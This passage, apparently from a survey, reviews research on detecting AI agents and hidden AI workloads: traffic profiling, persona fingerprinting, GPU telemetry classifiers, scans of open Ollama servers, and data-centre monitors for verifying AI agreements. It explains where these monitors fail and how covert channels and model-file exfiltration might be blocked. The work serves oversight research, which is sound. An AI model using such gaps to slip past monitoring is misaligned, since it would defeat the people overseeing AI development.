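Most of these lists came from the agents' own logs, which are cleaner than recorded network traffic. The researchers collected real packet traces only for AutoGen, which also contacted advertising and tracking sites. Even after simple filtering, the attack scored 0.565 for purpose and 0.625 for source. AutoGen also browsed less extensively, so noise may not explain the whole difference, but a provider should probably expect scores closer to these lower figures.

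In a second experiment, the researchers tried to infer personal traits from a simulated week of browsing. They took fictional people with 32 recorded traits each, chose five traits per person and had GPT-4o write 21 to 35 questions that reflected those five. AutoGen researched the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the traits from the sites AutoGen visited. For most of the 35 people tested, 12 to 14 traits scored above 0.7 for similarity, and for some, as many as 19 did. With three sessions instead of seven, usually six to ten traits scored above 0.7.

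Some of these traits are easy to guess without any traffic. Veteran status scored 0.90, but guessing "not a veteran" would be right for most adults. The five chosen traits were also deliberately built into the questions, and they generally scored higher than the other 27. The experiment still shows that a provider can learn more by linking a customer's sessions over several days, which it can easily do.

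Jeong and colleagues suggest that these agents are easy to tell from people because they visit so many sites in a short time, but they didn't test this against human browsing. A person who opens a few news pages can also contact dozens of domains within a minute, because each page loads advertisements and trackers. An observer would have to filter out those domains before the number of sites was much help in telling agents from people.

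### Recognising a browsing style without the names

The sizes and timing of the packets remain visible even if a VPN hides the names. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) tried to use these alone to recognise what kind of user an AI agent was imitating. They wrote 15 personas, such as a price-sensitive shopper and an impatient skimmer, and had a language model choose each step in character while a second agent operated the browser. The agents used ten websites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn.

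The researchers split the traffic into about 800,000 windows of 1,000 packets each. They trained a neural network to classify each window as one of the 15 personas or as another style, based on the length, direction and spacing of its packets. It was right about 84% of the time on traffic from all ten sites, compared with about 6% for random guessing. (Elsewhere the paper gives 80% for what appears to be the same test.) With a tenth of the training data, accuracy was 55%.

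The classifier was weakest on windows from the "other" styles, assigning an average of 34.4% of them to one of the 15 personas. Results were worst on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The classifier had trained on a class made up of such styles, so it would presumably make more errors on a style it had never encountered in any form.

No people took part, so the experiment can't show that an observer could profile a human user. It does suggest that changing an agent's instructions can change its browsing rhythm enough for a classifier to detect. Song, Wang and Martin say that this threatens users of VPNs and Tor, but they took each window from a single connection, and an observer of a VPN tunnel would first have to separate that connection from the others.

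### What a cloud operator can see

A cloud operator can collect several kinds of records without reading a customer's data. Like an internet provider, it can keep flow logs and, if the rented machine uses its DNS resolver, resolver logs. It can often measure how heavily the accelerators (the chips that run the model) are being used, and its billing system records who rented which hardware and for how long.

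An ordinary inference service, which answers other people's requests to a model, should leave different records from an agent. The table shows what one would expect from the way the two work:

| Record | Inference service | Agent and model on one rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Flow logs | Many outside addresses connect to the machine, which starts few connections itself | Few addresses connect to the machine, which starts connections to many sites |
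| Resolver logs | A few names, mostly for updates and storage | Search services, package indexes and the sites the task requires |
| Accelerator use | Rises and falls with the number of customers | Stops while a tool runs, then starts again |
| Billing | Accelerator hours and outgoing data | The same items |

Flow and resolver logs are the most useful of these, but they can mislead. A program that downloads news articles and summarises each one with a model would produce much the same logs as an agent, although it follows a fixed list. An inference service that offers web search also connects to many sites. If the agent runs on a laptop and only the model is in the cloud, the tool traffic never reaches the cloud operator, so the model looks like an inference service with one customer.

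Researchers have studied accelerator measurements more, mostly because governments might want to know who is training large models. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters on NVIDIA chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving to and from the chip. None of these counters reveals the model or its data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

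The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It found 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, so an operator with 10,000 machines doing other work would get about 300 false alarms. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult kinds of disguised training when the classifier hadn't seen them before. Classifiers trained on one type of data-centre chip usually stayed above 90% accuracy on another, but those trained on consumer graphics cards often fell below 50% on data-centre chips.

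Other projects measure electricity directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that a chip draws in five-second windows to classify its work, first as AI or not, then as training or inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether the power drawn by a whole facility could reveal undeclared training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that classifiers could use measurements from network switches as well as from the chips.

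None of these classifications includes agents. When an agent calls its model, the chip performs inference, just as it does for a chatbot. On a machine that serves a single agent, the pauses for tool calls might distinguish an agent from a chatbot, but a person who stops to read each answer causes pauses too. On a machine with many users, one user's requests would fill another's pauses.

The operator has fewer customers to search than an internet provider because it can start with those who rent accelerators, but the accelerator readings are no more specific as a result.

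### Scans for open model servers

Some private model servers are open to anyone who finds them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole IPv4 address space every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine. They counted an address if it gave the expected reply on Ollama's usual port, then requested its list of installed models.

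The scans found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% on just one. About 6% of the population changed from one day to the next. An observer could check the address of an unexplained stream against a scan, but the scan would need to be from about the same date.

The ten cloud and hosting companies with the most observations accounted for 46.7% of the total, counting each address once for every day it appeared. Alibaba Cloud was first at 9.75%. China had 29% of the observations and the United States 22%. These figures show where people leave servers open, which may differ from where they run models. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but many owners make their servers public by following container instructions or tutorials that change this setting. The scans couldn't find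 servers behind a firewall, on IPv6 or running other software such as vLLM.

The list of models also needs careful interpretation. The most common was smollm2:135m, which is only 271 MB. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that people install a common model and then leave the server alone. But Ollama has no built-in password, and its interface lets callers install models as well as use them, so a stranger may have put the model there. A listed model may also be unused.

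Matching an unfamiliar address to scan results would show that it hosts models, but not that the caller is an agent. An observer on the network path might not need traffic analysis, because Ollama's own interface uses unencrypted HTTP. The observer can read prompts on their way to the server unless its owner has added encryption.

### Network monitors at data centres

Researchers have also proposed placing monitors inside data centres to check compliance with possible international agreements on AI. These monitors would have far better access than an internet provider, because the operator would have agreed to let them in.

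*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that record a random sample of the data passing between server racks, servers or individual chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce, which requires unencrypted data or the decryption keys. Monitoring every link between chips would mean redesigning some of the surrounding hardware, and close coverage might take millions of devices. Monitors further from the chips would be easier to install but would miss more of the communication.

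Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring only the links between the data centre and the outside world. Their design works as follows:

1. The operator's gateway decrypts incoming traffic and passes it to the monitor.
2. The monitor rewrites some packet headers and evens out the timing, so that nobody can hide messages in them.
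3. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content changes, and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
4. The operator stores the full content.
5. The inspectors later choose hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which can rerun the declared work and compare the results.

Outgoing traffic passes through the same checks in the opposite direction. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

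1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the centre handles. Unlike the methods in earlier sections, the monitor deliberately removes the timing that a traffic classifier would use, and relies on content that the operator has promised to keep. If the declared work included running agents, the inspectors could check the agents' actual requests and replies.

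The design has not been built, and it would require a lot of cooperation from the operator, who would have to route every connection through the monitor, store the data for as long as the agreement requires and let someone watch the building for hidden cables or transmitters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a simpler use for joint monitoring of traffic in and out of data centres. It could make it harder to move a model's files out improperly.

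Monitors only cover buildings where someone has installed them. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computing hardware from their proposal. Baker and colleagues look to other methods to find it, such as tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, encouraging whistleblowers and using national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and suppliers' records could help, though a determined government might keep a site out of both.

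The framework also covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Someone can run an agent with a small open-weight model on a single graphics card at home, so even an agreement that worked perfectly at every large data centre wouldn't cover that agent.
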